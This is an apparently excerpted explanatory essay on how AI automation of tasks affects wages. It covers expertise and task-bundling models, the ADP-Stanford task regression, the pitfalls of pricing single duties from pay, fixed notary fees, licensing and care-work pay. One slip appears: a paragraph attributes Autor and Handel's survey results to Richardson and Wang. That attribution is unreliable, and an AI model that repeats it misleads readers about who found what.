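Relative wages rose in occupations that gained expert tasks or lost inexpert ones, and fell where the reverse happened. Employment moved in the opposite direction from wages. The number of tasks had a separate effect. Occupations that gained tasks grew, and those that lost tasks shrank. Autor and Thompson therefore compare a change in the number of tasks to a shift in the demand for workers, and a change in expertise to a shift in the supply of qualified workers.

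The accounting and inventory clerks, whose routine work computers took over, show how large the differences could be.

| | Employment, 1980 | Employment, 2018 | Real hourly pay, 1980 | Real hourly pay, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bookkeeping, accounting and auditing clerks | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | $13.07 | $18.17 |
| Stock and inventory clerks | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | $14.30 | $12.43 |

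Accounting clerks' pay rose by 39 per cent and their number fell by 31 per cent. Inventory clerks started out better paid, but their pay fell by 13 per cent and their number nearly tripled. Accounting clerks were left with problems that took training to solve, while inventory clerks were left with counting, stocking and weighing.

Other changes also affected these occupations, such as the growth of large warehouses. To get closer to cause and effect, Autor and Thompson calculated how the average expertise of each occupation would have changed if it had lost every routine task on its 1977 list. Expertise and wages fell in the occupations predicted to lose expertise and rose in those predicted to gain it. Because the calculation uses only the 1977 lists, changes that firms later made for other reasons cannot have affected it. However, occupations with different kinds of routine work may have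 differed in other ways.

The employment results are harder to interpret. The model assumes that demand for each occupation's output is elastic, so in the model the number of accounting clerks falls because fewer people qualify. Autor and Thompson acknowledge that the number may instead have fallen because clients already had all the bookkeeping they wanted. The rise in clerks' pay suggests scarcity, because a surplus of clerks would have pushed pay down. But as with the travel agents, average pay could also have risen because lower-paid clerks left.

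Early evidence on AI itself fits the theory. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) reports that Klein Teeselink and Carey studied job postings in 39 countries and found that the launch of ChatGPT predicted slightly higher wages over the next two and a half years in jobs where AI could do the lower-skill tasks. Job advertisements also support part of the mechanism. *The Remainder Effect* (Bessen, Denk and Meng, 2022) found that employers asked for more detailed skills after they automated, and that such skills matter a great deal for pay.

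The O-ring model helps explain how much the remaining work is worth to an employer, and the expertise model helps explain how much of that value the worker can keep. If AI drafts a patent translation and leaves a person to settle the terminology, that work may become more valuable and the translator may keep more of the value. If AI leaves someone only to check that no page is missing, the check may be essential to the client, but almost anyone can do it, so the worker may keep little of its value.

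### Colleagues in the same job

Two people with the same job title and similar pay can be good at different things, so automation can help one and hurt the other. Autor and Thompson's model leaves this out because it ranks everyone on a single scale of expertise. *Job Transformation, Specialization, and the Labor Market Effects of AI* (Freund and Mann, 2025) models these differences. Each occupation assigns weights to its tasks, and a worker's wage depends on how well their skills match those weights. When a machine takes over a task completely, that task's weight falls to zero and the other weights rise in proportion.

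The effect on a worker's pay is

$$\Delta \log w = \Delta\mu + A\,(\bar{s} - s^{*})$$

where $\Delta\mu$ is a change shared by everyone in the occupation, $A$ is the weight of the automated task, $s^{*}$ is the worker's skill at that task, and $\bar{s}$ is the worker's average skill at the remaining tasks, weighted by their new importance. Skills are in logarithms. The bracket is positive for people who are better at what remains than at what the machine took over, and negative for everyone else.

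Suppose two lawyers each spend 40 per cent of their time processing documents and 60 per cent with clients, so they would have the same AI exposure score. Anna is one and a half times as productive as a typical colleague at documents and typical with clients. Ben is typical at documents and one and a half times as productive with clients. Before AI, Anna earns 18 per cent more than a typical lawyer in the firm and Ben earns 28 per cent more. If AI takes over all the document work and nothing else changes, Anna loses her premium and her pay falls by 15 per cent. Ben's premium rises to 50 per cent.

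To estimate who resembles Anna and who resembles Ben, Freund and Mann grouped about 19,000 O\*NET tasks into 38 kinds and had a language model estimate how each occupation divides its time among them. They then inferred people's skills from their jobs and wages in a long-running US survey, the National Longitudinal Survey of Youth 1979. For example, if someone has worked as both a software engineer and an economist, their wage as an engineer indicates how well they code. Their wage as an economist, which depends on writing as well as coding, then helps show how well they write.

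In the October 2025 version, office workers who excelled at processing information lost the most. They left for their next-best occupation at lower pay. Colleagues who were better at dealing with customers or coordinating work stayed and earned more. The largest gains went to newcomers whose weak information skills had kept them out of these occupations. McKay (2026), in *How much of your job will AI take over*, notes that average wages in the affected occupations went up. But much of that rise came from the change in who worked there, so it is weak evidence of how the original staff fared.

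The projections changed when Freund and Mann (2026) let the price of each occupation's output adjust and modelled AI as automating part of many tasks, based on ratings by Eloundou and colleagues. In the new projections, presented in slides from June, workers in moderately exposed occupations gain on average because they can concentrate on what they do best, while those in highly exposed occupations lose on average because AI takes over what they do best. People who stay in highly exposed occupations now have both the biggest gains and the biggest losses. Many of those who lose have no better job to move to, because AI also lowers what they could earn in the jobs they would most likely switch to.

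Freund and Mann project higher returns to social skills and skilled manual work, and lower returns to analytical skills. As a result, low earners do slightly better than high earners. The average effects by wage level are small, ranging from a loss of about 1 per cent to a gain of about 3 per cent. Individual effects are much larger. The scale on their chart for people who stay or leave runs from a loss of roughly a third to a gain of a fifth.

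These are projections for a hypothetical scenario, and the model's assumptions rule out some of the outcomes people worry about most. In the model, nobody becomes unemployed and skills never change, so Anna cannot get better with clients. The projections also rely on the outdated 2023 exposure ratings. The division between workers like Anna and workers like Ben seems more dependable than the size of any projection, because it follows from jobs combining tasks and people differing in what they are good at.

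### When the gain disappears

In the O-ring example, two machines raised the most a firm could pay a worker from $100 to $260 a day. That figure assumes the price stays the same when every worker produces three times as much. Suppose instead that all firms adopt the machines, no workers leave, and buyers treat a result of three times the quality as three times as much of the service. With a demand elasticity of 2, each worker would bring in $173 a day, or $133 after paying for the machines, so about a fifth of the original gain would remain. With an elasticity of 1, buyers would spend no more than before, and only $60 would be left for the worker after paying for the machines.

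Inelastic demand can therefore cancel the gain even when the remaining task is a true bottleneck. Pay doesn't have to end up lower, though, because some workers can leave. If they can earn $100 a day elsewhere and the elasticity of demand is 0.5, they will leave until those who stay also earn $100. About half would go, but someone looking only at wages would see no change.

In *The Labor Market Impact of Occupation-Specific Technical Change*, Carpena and Galle (2026) give a more general condition, which is that better machines raise demand for an occupation's workers when customers respond more strongly to a lower price than firms do to the chance to replace workers with machines. The effect on relative pay depends on how easily people move between occupations. Outsiders who can learn the remaining duties in a month will soon compete away most of a pay rise, but existing workers may keep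 much of it for years if entry takes a six-year degree.

Workers also lose bargaining power when AI could credibly take over the last task, even if it would do the task worse and no firm has yet used it that way. In the money example, with revenue again proportional to output, a firm with two machines could fire the worker and rent a third machine for $20 a day. The better the third machine does the last task, the less the firm needs to pay to keep the worker.

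| Quality of a machine on the last task (the human's is 1) | What the firm would keep without a worker | Most it would pay the worker |
|---|---|---|
| No machine can do it | Nothing | $260 |
| 1/3 | $40 | $220 |
| 2/3 | $140 | $120 |
| 4/5 | $180 | $80 |
| 1 | $240 | $20 |

When the machine is four-fifths as good as the human, the worker's maximum pay is already below the $100 it was before AI, even though the worker is still better at the task than any machine and may still have the job. Gans warns that pay becomes less predictable as full automation becomes credible, because the worker contributes more while the firm's alternative also improves.

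Pay follows a similar path in Autor and Thompson's formal model, where automation moves up from the less expert tasks to the more expert ones. Specialists gain while machines take over the easier parts of their work. Once machines can do every expert task in an occupation, anyone can do what is left, so its wage drops to that of other unskilled work. In the model, automation always raises total output but also always leaves somebody worse off.

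Few occupations seemed to have reached that point by July 2026. Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, wrote that month that no occupation in O\*NET had all its tasks handled by Claude, the company's AI. As Lichtenberg reports, McCrory also found that unemployment had not risen, relative to other workers, among those whose jobs contain many tasks that people use Claude to automate. But hiring of young people in highly exposed jobs had softened. The unemployment figures are some reassurance about the present, but given Imas's point about the last task, they are weak evidence about the future.

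Across a whole economy, wages depend on how many tasks machines still can't do. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), wages at first rise with automation as the economy becomes more productive, then decline as machines displace more labour. If task complexity has a limit, machines eventually do every task and wages collapse, however much people save and invest. If it has no limit, wages can rise forever as long as enough very complex tasks remain, but otherwise they eventually collapse too.

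Average pay could hold up for a long time while total labour income collapses. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) separates the number of jobs that people still fill from the average income per job, and shows that a fall in the number of jobs alone can make total labour income collapse. If 1,000 people in an occupation earn $80,000 each and automation leaves 200 of them earning $120,000 each, average pay rises by half, but total pay falls from $80 million to $24 million.

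## Reading the price of a single task from wages

A lawyer's or pharmacist's wage is a single figure that doesn't show how much is paid for each duty. But jobs combine tasks in different ways, so economists can estimate how pay varies with a particular task. They usually do this with regression, a statistical method that finds the weights on several factors that best account for differences in pay.

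Take three invented computing jobs and two tasks.

| Job | Designs systems | Maintains equipment | Hourly pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architect | Yes | No | $50 |
| Technician | No | Yes | $34 |
| Engineer | Yes | Yes | $44 |

The engineer maintains equipment and designs systems. The technician does only the maintenance and earns $10 less than the engineer, while the architect does only the design and earns $6 more than the engineer. A regression on these jobs therefore gives design a coefficient of $10 and maintenance a coefficient of −$6, with a baseline of $40 for a job that involves neither.

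With thousands of workers and many tasks, the equation is usually

$$\ln w_{it} = \alpha + \sum_{k}\beta_k T_{ikt} + \gamma X_{it} + \varepsilon_{it}$$

where $w_{it}$ is the pay of worker $i$ in year $t$, and $T_{ikt}$ is 1 if the worker's job includes task $k$ and 0 if it doesn't. $X_{it}$ stands for other things that affect pay, such as age and employer, and $\varepsilon_{it}$ is whatever the equation leaves unexplained. Because pay is in logarithms, a coefficient $\beta_k$ of 0.10 means that jobs with the task pay about 10 per cent more than jobs without it, among workers who are alike in everything else the equation records.

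The coefficient compares different jobs, so it doesn't measure how one worker's pay would change if their duties changed. Jobs that include maintenance pay less, but the architect would not necessarily lose $6 an hour by agreeing to look after the servers, and employers don't think maintenance has negative value.

### The ADP-Stanford study

*Unbundling jobs* (Richardson and Wang, 2026), published in July 2026, reports a regression of this kind for information technology (IT) workers. It came from a joint project of the Stanford Digital Economy Lab and ADP, a payroll company whose data cover roughly one in six US workers, according to Fortune (2026). Richardson and Wang started with more than 5 million job postings linked to more than 9 million workers on ADP's payroll records. From these they selected about 7,000 people in certain IT jobs at more than 600 employers between 2019 and 2025,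 with over 20,000 worker-years of pay.

They described the jobs using 25 work activities from O\*NET, and controlled for age, gender, year and company characteristics. They also compared pay in 2023–2025 with pay in 2019–2022 to see which activities had lost value since AI tools became widely available.

| | Lost value after 2022 | Not listed as losing value |
|---|---|---|
| Higher pay | Developing models of systems, processes or products; explaining technical details | Advising others on technology; designing databases; designing electrical or electronic systems; designing structures or facilities; directing technical work; writing technical specifications |
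| Lower pay | Diagnosing system or equipment problems | Maintaining equipment; monitoring computer operations; analysing system performance; researching technology designs or applications; developing news, entertainment or artistic content |
| On neither pay list | Documenting technical designs and procedures; setting up computer systems and networks | The other nine activities |

Design work was mostly associated with higher pay, and maintenance and monitoring with lower pay. The tasks that lost value after 2022 fit this pattern less neatly. IT Brew's *Employers are paying less for certain IT tasks* described them as routine, which may be true of setting up a network but is hardly true of developing models.

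Jobs that included explaining technical details paid more, but the activity lost value after 2022. Both findings can be true. If such jobs paid, for example, 12 per cent more before 2023 and 4 per cent more afterwards, explaining would count both as an activity that earned a premium and as one that lost value. AI may have reduced the premium by writing decent explanations itself. Of the study's results, this one is the hardest to reconcile with the expectation that AI will take over technical work and leave the price of communication intact. But advising others on technology also involves communication, and it earned a premium without appearing among the losses, so the study doesn't support the view that communication in general is losing value either.

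Richardson and Wang call the study an early proof of concept. They list the activities without giving coefficient sizes, so a reader can't tell whether explaining lost a tenth of its premium or all of it. The sample also has about three years of pay per worker out of a possible seven, so the comparison before and after 2022 is partly between different people.

Richardson and Wang divide their data by date, which does not measure how much workers used AI. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, surveyed US workers and found that in most occupations and tasks, fewer than half used generative AI. Interest rates also rose and technology companies laid off many workers around the dividing date, which could also have changed what employers paid for. A stronger test would check whether the premium fell most for the tasks in which workers had adopted AI most, and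 Bick and colleagues' task-level adoption figures would make that possible.

Seth Robinson, a researcher at the IT trade association CompTIA, told IT Brew he had a more basic objection. He thought it was useful to understand the parts of a job but said that jobs can't be broken down into them, and he was reluctant to draw conclusions about whole roles from individual skills. Labour economists have worked on a version of this problem for decades.

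### Skills that workers cannot sell separately

A skill, as Autor (2013), in *The "Task Approach" to Labor Markets*, defines it, is part of the worker's stock of capabilities for doing tasks. A simple theory of wages gives each skill one price everywhere. In the notation of Heckman (2023), in *Wage Equations Part 1*, worker $i$ earns

$$W_i = \sum_k \pi_k X_{ik}$$

where $X_{ik}$ is the amount of skill $k$ the worker has and $\pi_k$ is its price. If this were true, a regression of wages on skills could recover the prices.

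Workers can't sell each of their skills separately to whoever pays most for it, so a skill need not have the same price in every sector. An employer who hires a good coder, for example, also gets that person's ability to talk to clients, which no other employer can use during those hours. In *The Importance of Bundling in a Gorman-Lancaster Model of Earnings*, Heckman and Scheinkman (1987) worked out when a skill would still have the same price in every sector. They then tested whether prices were uniform in US data and rejected that hypothesis.

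To see how this affects a regression, suppose software firms pay $30 an hour for each unit of coding skill and $10 for each unit of communication skill, while consultancies pay $15 and $25. Each worker takes the better offer.

| Worker | Coding | Communication | Offer from a software firm | Offer from a consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coder | 2 | 1 | $70 | $55 |
| Communicator | 1 | 2 | $50 | $65 |
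| Generalist | 1 | 1 | $40 | $40 |

The coder earns $70 at a software firm and the communicator earns $65 at a consultancy. A researcher who saw only those two wages and assumed one price per skill would estimate the price of coding at $25 and of communication at $20. No employer in the example pays either price. At those prices, the generalist would earn $45, but the generalist's best offer is $40.

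The generalist would gain most from selling the skills separately. At the same prices, a software firm would pay $30 for the coding and a consultancy $25 for the communication, for a total of $55. But if everyone could do this, each skill would end up with a single price. If those prices were $24 and $19, the generalist would earn $43, while the coder's pay would fall to $67 and the communicator's to $62. Chone and Kramarz (2022), in *Matching Workers' Skills and Firms' Technologies*, use a model with many kinds of workers and firms to show the same general result, that generalists gain and specialists lose when markets open for individual skills, for example through outsourcing or online platforms. They also cite descriptive evidence from Sweden that generalists' position has improved over time.

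In their model, opening those markets also makes a wage the sum of each skill times its price, as the regression assumes. So the method works best once workers can sell their skills separately, but by then the prices and wages have changed. In a permanent job that still bundles tasks, the closest thing to a price is a shadow price, which is what a little more of the task would be worth even though nobody pays for it separately. *The Directions of Technical Change* (2026) notes that these shadow prices depend on each worker's mix of skills, so they can differ between two colleagues with the same duties.

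Choné, Kramarz and Nordström Skans, in *Wage Markdowns and the Sorting of Workers to Firms*, find that skill prices differ between firms even when wage-setting is fully competitive, because workers' skills come in bundles. So none of this requires weak competition between employers.

### Workers choose their jobs

People also choose work that suits them, which makes pay a poor guide to what a task would earn for someone else. Autor and Handel (2013) argue in *Putting Tasks to the Test* that economists have some reason to expect a common market return on a year of schooling, because it is a lasting investment with a cost. Tasks differ because workers can change them by changing jobs, and they tend to move to occupations that reward what they do well. The pay of people who already do a task therefore overstates what an average person would gain by taking it up, unless people who are good at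 one task are usually good at the others too.

A regression can even give a useful task a negative coefficient. For example, suppose a lawyer and a site manager each spend four hours a day on analysis, and the site manager, who has no legal training, also spends two hours on physical work. An hour of analysis is worth $80 at the law firm and $40 on the building site, while an hour of physical work would be worth $5 at the firm and is worth $25 on the site. For these hours, the lawyer earns $320 and the site manager $210. Since both do the same amount of analysis, a regression would attribute the $110 gap to the physical work and give it a coefficient of −$55 an hour, although it adds value in both places. The error arises because physical work is most common where analysis pays least.

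Autor and Handel surveyed US workers about their own tasks instead of assuming that everyone in an occupation does the same things, and got usable answers from 1,333 people. Their measure of abstract work combined reading long documents, using mathematics, solving problems that take at least half an hour and supervising others. The table shows roughly how pay differed for workers who did one standard deviation more of each kind of work.

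| Kind of work | No other controls | Same education, experience and demographics | Same occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract | +20% | +12% | +7% |
| Routine | −10% | −3% | −3% |
| Manual | −19% | −11% | −15% |

Almost two-thirds of the apparent premium for abstract work disappears when Richardson and Wang compare people in the same occupation. The remainder is still sizeable, so tasks do help predict pay among people with the same job title. But the estimate depends a good deal on the controls, and the ones they list don't include education.

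The estimates also depend on how tasks are defined. Autor and Handel's measure of routine work combined time spent on short, repetitive tasks with a complete lack of face-to-face contact with customers, suppliers or students. Part of the apparent wage penalty for repetition could therefore come from never dealing with people. When they added O\*NET's measures to the same regression as their own, manual work had a coefficient of −0.18 on their measure and 0.11 on O\*NET's. Depending on which measure they chose, a reader could conclude that physical work lowers pay or raises it.

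Defining the task precisely wouldn't solve this problem because, as Autor and Thompson point out, the same task can require expertise in one occupation and very little in another. Explaining technical details might be the hardest part of a help-desk worker's day and one of the easiest parts of a chip designer's, but a single coefficient for that task averages over both.

### What job advertisements leave out

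Richardson and Wang took their tasks from job postings, which describe the job an employer wanted to fill. The person hired may do something else, and postings rarely include how many hours each duty takes.

Standard task lists have gaps too. Nordqvist (2026), in *Worker interviews uncover job tasks missing from standard occupation lists*, reports on TaskNet, a Stanford project in which researchers interviewed 132 workers in six occupations and identified 79 tasks that O\*NET doesn't list. Richardson and Wang's broader activities might cover some of these tasks, but only if the job advert mentioned them.

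When a duty is missing from the data, a regression tends to attribute its pay to the listed tasks that usually accompany it. In the three-job example, suppose that the architect and the engineer are also accountable for failures, that employers pay $7 an hour for this, and that no advert mentions it. Design still gets a coefficient of $10, although only $3 of that is for designing. This is a serious weakness for anyone trying to price the remaining duties of a profession. An advert for a database designer will probably mention databases, but is much less likely to mention that the firm will dismiss the designer if customers' records disappear.

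### When the job changes during the study

Some researchers put a measure of AI exposure, instead of individual tasks, into the wage equation. Chanoi and Bangert Drowns (2025), in *AI exposure by U.S. occupations and work tasks*, found that higher exposure went with slightly higher pay. They also found that people in well-paid jobs requiring a lot of education were more likely to encounter AI, so the result doesn't show that AI raised anyone's wage.

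Comparing changes in pay over time solves some of that problem, but firms may redesign jobs in the meantime. Gans criticizes wage estimates for ignoring this, and warned in the May 2026 abstract of *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation* that a regression can therefore "mis-sign" the effect of AI exposure, showing a gain where there was a loss or the reverse.

For example, suppose AI lowers the pay for an occupation's existing work by 5 per cent. If firms then add client work that raises pay by 12 percentage points, the regression shows exposed workers gaining 7 per cent. If firms instead move the expert duties to someone else and pay falls by another 12 points, it shows a loss of 17 per cent. Both figures could accurately describe the change in pay for those jobs, but neither measures the change in the price of the original work. Gans found no general rule for the direction of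 the error, which depends on how redesign varies with exposure. A researcher therefore can't correct for it without knowing how the jobs changed.

The abstract as of October 2026 no longer includes this warning, so it is safer to cite the warning as a finding of the earlier version. The current abstract still gives a reason to doubt task coefficients. If a job's wage reflects only its most expert task, as in Gans's model of job boundaries, the coefficient on an easier task mostly reflects which harder tasks employers combine it with.

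Moving job boundaries could also account for the puzzling result on explaining technical details. A firm might have two engineers on $60 an hour, whose adverts mention explaining, and two support workers on $40, whose adverts don't, so the pay gap is $20. If the firm later asks one support worker to explain things too, average pay among the three people who explain is $53.33 and the gap shrinks to $13.33. Explaining appears to have lost a third of its value, although nobody's pay has changed. ADP's payroll records could help test this explanation if they follow the same people for long enough, because a real fall in the price of explaining should also show up in the pay of engineers who did it all along.

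## The argument from pay to value

Because wages reveal so little about the price of a single duty, many people reason from a simpler observation. They see that AI has taken over an occupation's visible task and the occupation is doing fine, and they conclude that the task was never the occupation's purpose. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, argued this way about radiologists in an interview quoted in Healthcare Economist's *With AI, why do we still have radiologists?* (2026). He said that AI could read scans better than people by about 2020, yet the number of radiologists grew, because their purpose is to diagnose disease. *The billable hour is a trust contract. AI just broke the terms* (Alarie, 2026) makes a similar claim about professional fees, arguing that the billable hour "was always just a stand-in for something harder to measure".

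When the argument is about pay, it runs like this:

1. AI does the visible task cheaply and to the buyer's standard.
2. Buyers are free to buy that task alone.
3. Pay for the occupation has not fallen.
4. Nobody pays much for what is nearly free.

So the occupation's pay is now for the remaining duties.

5. Buyers pay now for the same things they paid for before AI.

So the visible task was never what buyers valued.

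The conclusions about present pay and about the past need different evidence. A client's current invoices can help show what the client pays for today, but not what the client wanted from a lawyer in 2019.

### Whether pay is now for the remaining duties

AI that does well in tests may do worse on a buyer's own work. Suppose AI drafts a contract for $2 but makes a serious mistake in one contract out of ten, and each mistake costs the client $1,000. On average, the AI draft costs $102, while a lawyer who charges $60 and makes such a mistake once in 200 contracts costs $65. A client who chooses the lawyer may be paying only for more reliable drafting.

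This objection no longer holds once AI is as reliable as the lawyer, because the AI draft then costs only $7 and there must be another reason anyone pays $60. But the comparison has to include the risks in the buyer's own cases. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026) models how an organisation assigns a task to a person or an AI system based on cost and risk.

The law may also prevent clients from buying the task alone. In the Netherlands, people need a notary, a state-appointed lawyer who draws up official documents, to transfer a house, make a will or set up a limited company. Even a client who would be happy with an AI draft has to pay the notary, so the payment isn't evidence that the client wants the notary's advice.

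A defender of the argument could look instead at services that clients buy voluntarily, such as the estate planning and mediation that Dutch notaries also sell. *Liberalisation of the Dutch notary profession* (Kuijpers, Noailly and Vollaard, 2005) reports that official deeds brought in about 94 per cent of notaries' turnover and that legal advice was part of the other 6 per cent. This might mean that few clients want advice by itself, but clients also get advice with their deeds, so they have less reason to buy it separately.

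Pay can also stay steady for reasons unrelated to what buyers want from the job. A hospital with a three-year contract pays the agreed rate until the contract ends, whatever it now thinks of the work. Growing demand can also hide a fall in pay caused by AI. If extra customers raised pay by 20 per cent and AI lowered it by a sixth, pay would be unchanged. Fortune (2026) reports that Huang himself mentioned a large backlog of patients when he explained the demand for radiologists. Comparing pay in newly signed contracts with pay in similar occupations that AI has barely affected would deal with much of this problem.

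Gans points out that two jobs can have the same wage and paid hours but differ in the total time people work. If an employee on $2,000 a week goes from 40 hours to 50 without extra pay, their hourly pay falls from $50 to $40, but the payroll records don't change.

The conclusion about present pay doesn't depend on pay staying level. If pay falls from $100 to $70, the $70 is still too much for a nearly free task, so it must be for something else. Level pay matters more to the claim about the past, because it suggests that the visible task never contributed to the old wage.

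The premise that nobody pays much for what is nearly free has good theoretical support. In the *Organizing Intelligence* (2026) model, once firms use machines, the cost of renting one anchors the prices of tasks, and workers earn the value of whichever task they do best. In practice, buyers have to notice the cheaper option. In a Dutch survey that Kuijpers and colleagues describe, only 14 per cent of respondents had compared notaries' fees in 2002, and 9 per cent said that price really affected their choice. Such inattention could keep an old price in place for years, but it is a better explanation for families who see a notary once or twice in their lives than for a bank that buys legal work every week.

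Employers also keep paying for cheap tasks inside a job. In an example from Demirer and colleagues, a professor does small chores as well as research and teaching. The university pays the professor's full rate for an hour of chores in order to get the research and teaching, so this case fits the argument better than it first appears to.

### Whether buyers always paid for the same things

Suppose that before AI, a client paid a lawyer $1,000 for a contract, when other firms would have charged $700 for the drafting alone and $300 for the advice alone. AI now does the drafting for almost nothing. The lawyer spends the freed time on the client's negotiating strategy, and the client gladly pays $1,000 for the better advice. The argument's conclusion that the client now pays for the remaining duties is true in this case. But 70 per cent of the old fee was for drafting, so the client did value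 the visible task before AI.

The gap arises because automation can make the remaining duties more valuable, as in the O-ring model of Gans and Goldfarb. To defend the claim about the past, someone would need to show that this didn't happen, and old prices could help. If clients had paid law firms $950 for the advice alone before AI, the drafting would look like a small part of the original fee.

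Even old prices might not establish what each task is worth when the tasks are complements. Say a contract is worth $1,000 to the client, but the draft is useless without the advice and the advice is useless without a draft to sign. Taking away either one loses the full $1,000. The two losses add up to $2,000, so there is no single correct way to divide the $1,000 between the two tasks.

Huang's claim has a similar problem. According to Fortune, he told the podcast host Joe Rogan that studying images is "simply a task in service of diagnosing the disease". He is right that patients want a diagnosis rather than a reading of their scan. But when only a person could read the scan, patients who needed a diagnosis had good reason to pay for the reading.

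### A notary whose fee the law fixes

Notaries in Germany must charge exactly the statutory fee, which depends partly on the value of the transaction, according to DSC Legal's *Notary Fees*. The notaries' official page *Which are the fees for conducting a notarial online procedure?* explains that one price covers everything from consultation and drafting to notarisation. Philip Bender, who works for the German Federal Chamber of Notaries, lists neutral advice, plain explanations of legal language and more equal bargaining power among the benefits notaries provide.

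When the law sets a professional's fee, neither a stable fee nor a falling one is evidence of what clients value. A notary might receive a legally fixed €1,000 for a house sale that takes eight hours, six of them spent on drafting. If AI reduces the drafting to a few minutes and the fee stays the same, then by the argument from pay to value, clients must have been paying for neutral advice all along. But the notary would also receive €1,000 for hurried, useless advice. If parliament then halved the fee, the notary would earn half as much per sale, even if clients valued the advice as highly as ever.

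Something close to the next step of this experiment happened in the Netherlands in October 1999, when the government ended fixed fees for notaries but kept their legal monopoly. Kuijpers and colleagues report the fees for common family services before and after the change.

| Service | Fixed fee, October 1999 | Average fee, April 2002 | Average fee, September 2004 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will | €145 | €245 | €286 |
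| Partnership agreement | €279 | €353 | €388 |
| Marriage contract and two wills | €541 | €758 | €868 |

The price of a will almost doubled in five years, while most fees for property work fell. Under the fixed fees, notaries had used earnings from property work to subsidise family services, so the old price of €145 was a poor guide to what a will cost to produce or what clients would pay. About 40 per cent of notaries' offices still did this after the reform.

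Deregulating fees doesn't explain the whole increase. Changes in inheritance law had also made wills more complicated to draw up, and legal charges had risen. The quality of the service may have changed too. Van den Bergh and Montangie (2006) conclude from the Dutch reform and an earlier one in England and Wales that deregulation doesn't guarantee lower prices. In the Dutch case, they also consider the concern that competition may reduce quality justified.

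### When pay falls

If pay falls after AI takes over the visible task, that doesn't show that the remaining duties were worthless. If a worker's pay falls from $100 to $70, somebody still pays $70 for those duties. And pay may fall because more people can now do the job, as happened to the inventory clerks whom Autor and Thompson studied, rather than because buyers want the work less.

Displaced workers can also push pay down by crowding into the tasks that machines don't do. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) models this effect alongside an opposing one, in which better machines make workers more productive and raise their wages. In that model, when tasks are poor substitutes for one another, the two effects eventually cancel out and wages stop growing, even though the remaining work is essential to production.

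Dutch notaries' income fell sharply after their early years of free pricing. In 2009, about two-thirds of the country's 800 notary firms asked their professional body to campaign for minimum fees on property transactions, according to DutchNews' *Notaries call for minimum fees* (2009). The firms claimed that average turnover had fallen by 25 per cent that year and profits by 70 per cent, and they blamed a price war and the recession. A firm with €100 of revenue and €64 of fixed costs would lose about 70 per cent of its profit if its revenue fell by a quarter, even if its remaining clients valued its advice as much as before.

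Income can also disappear because a professional never charged for the duties that remain. If an adviser recommends investments for free and lives on commission from selling them, a cheap AI broker can eliminate the commission while clients still want the advice. The adviser then earns nothing until they start charging for it. Better evidence that the advice was worthless would be clients refusing to buy it separately at a low price, even though they knew what they were turning down.

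### Water, diamonds and cheap summaries

The final step of the argument moves from what buyers pay for to what they value. An old puzzle in economics is why water, which people die without, is so cheap, while diamonds, which hardly anyone needs, are so expensive. Prices follow marginal value, which is the value of one more unit. A household might pay $1,000 a month for its first cubic metre of water rather than go without, but only $3 for the tenth, which it uses on the lawn. At $3 per cubic metre, it buys ten and pays $30 for a supply worth well over $1,000 to it. Diamonds are so scarce that even the last one sold goes to someone willing to pay a lot.

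Cheap AI can make a visible task more like water, which costs little but is worth a great deal in total. Suppose a company used to pay $200 each for summaries of its ten most important contracts every month, and AI now summarises 500 contracts just as well for $1 each. The monthly bill falls from $2,000 to $500. But the original ten summaries are still worth at least $200 each to the company, and the other 490 are worth at least $1 each, so the total is worth at least $2,490. The company spends three-quarters less on summaries and gets more out of them. The smaller bill doesn't show that the company has stopped valuing summaries or that it never valued them.

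### Pay that comes from a licence

Scarcity can come from the law as well as from nature. In *A Welfare Analysis of Occupational Licensing in U.S. States*, Kleiner and Soltas (2022) compared occupations that some states license and others don't (dental assistants, for example, need a licence in Minnesota but not in Wisconsin). They estimate that licensing all of an occupation's workers, rather than none, raises its wages by 15 per cent and reduces its employment by 29 per cent. Research from the Cato Institute estimates a smaller effect on pay, about 8.4 per cent where the government requires a licence for the job.

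Kleiner and Soltas find that customers are also willing to pay more for licensed work, which offsets 80 per cent of the price increase, so not all of the 15 per cent is a rent. If the price of a service goes from $100 to $115, customers consider it worth $12 more and are only $3 worse off. For a typical new entrant, the higher wages make up for only about 60 per cent of the cost of the compulsory training. Existing workers can do much better if the new rules exempt them from the training, because they get the higher wage without that cost.

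Kleiner and Soltas estimate that licensing destroys about 12 per cent of the value that workers and customers get from trading in these occupations. Workers bear 70 per cent of the loss, even though their hourly pay goes up. Pay can therefore rise while both workers and customers get less value from the trade.

Kleiner and Soltas warn that their main findings are uninformative about doctors and lawyers, whom every state licenses. Extrapolating to such occupations, they estimate that licensing raises customers' willingness to pay by 50 per cent, enough to make it beneficial on balance. This estimate is much less certain than the result for dental assistants, because there are no unlicensed doctors to compare with licensed ones.

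Licensing also complicates the claim that pay is now for the remaining duties. If AI did all the drafting for a house sale and only a few people had the legal right to sign the result, part of the fee might be for access to one of those people. If the government issued more licences, that part could disappear even though the work stayed the same.

### Low pay in care work

Many of the duties that AI leaves to professionals, such as calming a frightened patient or explaining a diagnosis to a family, resemble care work, which tends to pay badly. *Gender Inequality, Bargaining, and Pay in Care Services in the United States* (Folbre, Gautham and Smith, 2023) compares full-time workers in care services (health, education and social services) with those in business services, a group that includes finance and public administration. Between 2014 and 2019, workers in care services earned about 19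 per cent less per hour than those in business services with similar education, experience and broad occupation. For professionals the gap was about 26 per cent.

Folbre and colleagues offer several explanations for care workers' low pay that have little to do with how useful the work is. The quality of care is hard to measure, and many of the people who receive it, such as young children or patients with dementia, can't shop around. People who care about their patients may also be less willing to press for higher pay. Hospitals usually charge a daily fee rather than billing for particular nursing services, so a nurse who spots an infection early adds nothing to the bill.

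Much of the benefit also comes later, or goes to people who never pay the worker. Folbre and colleagues cite an estimate that replacing a teacher in the bottom 5 per cent with an average one would raise students' lifetime income by more than $250,000 in today's money, far more than a teacher earns in a year. In Equitable Growth's *Care work as a team sport*, Folbre compares such jobs to defending in American football, where each player's contribution is much harder to measure, and so harder to reward, than in baseball.

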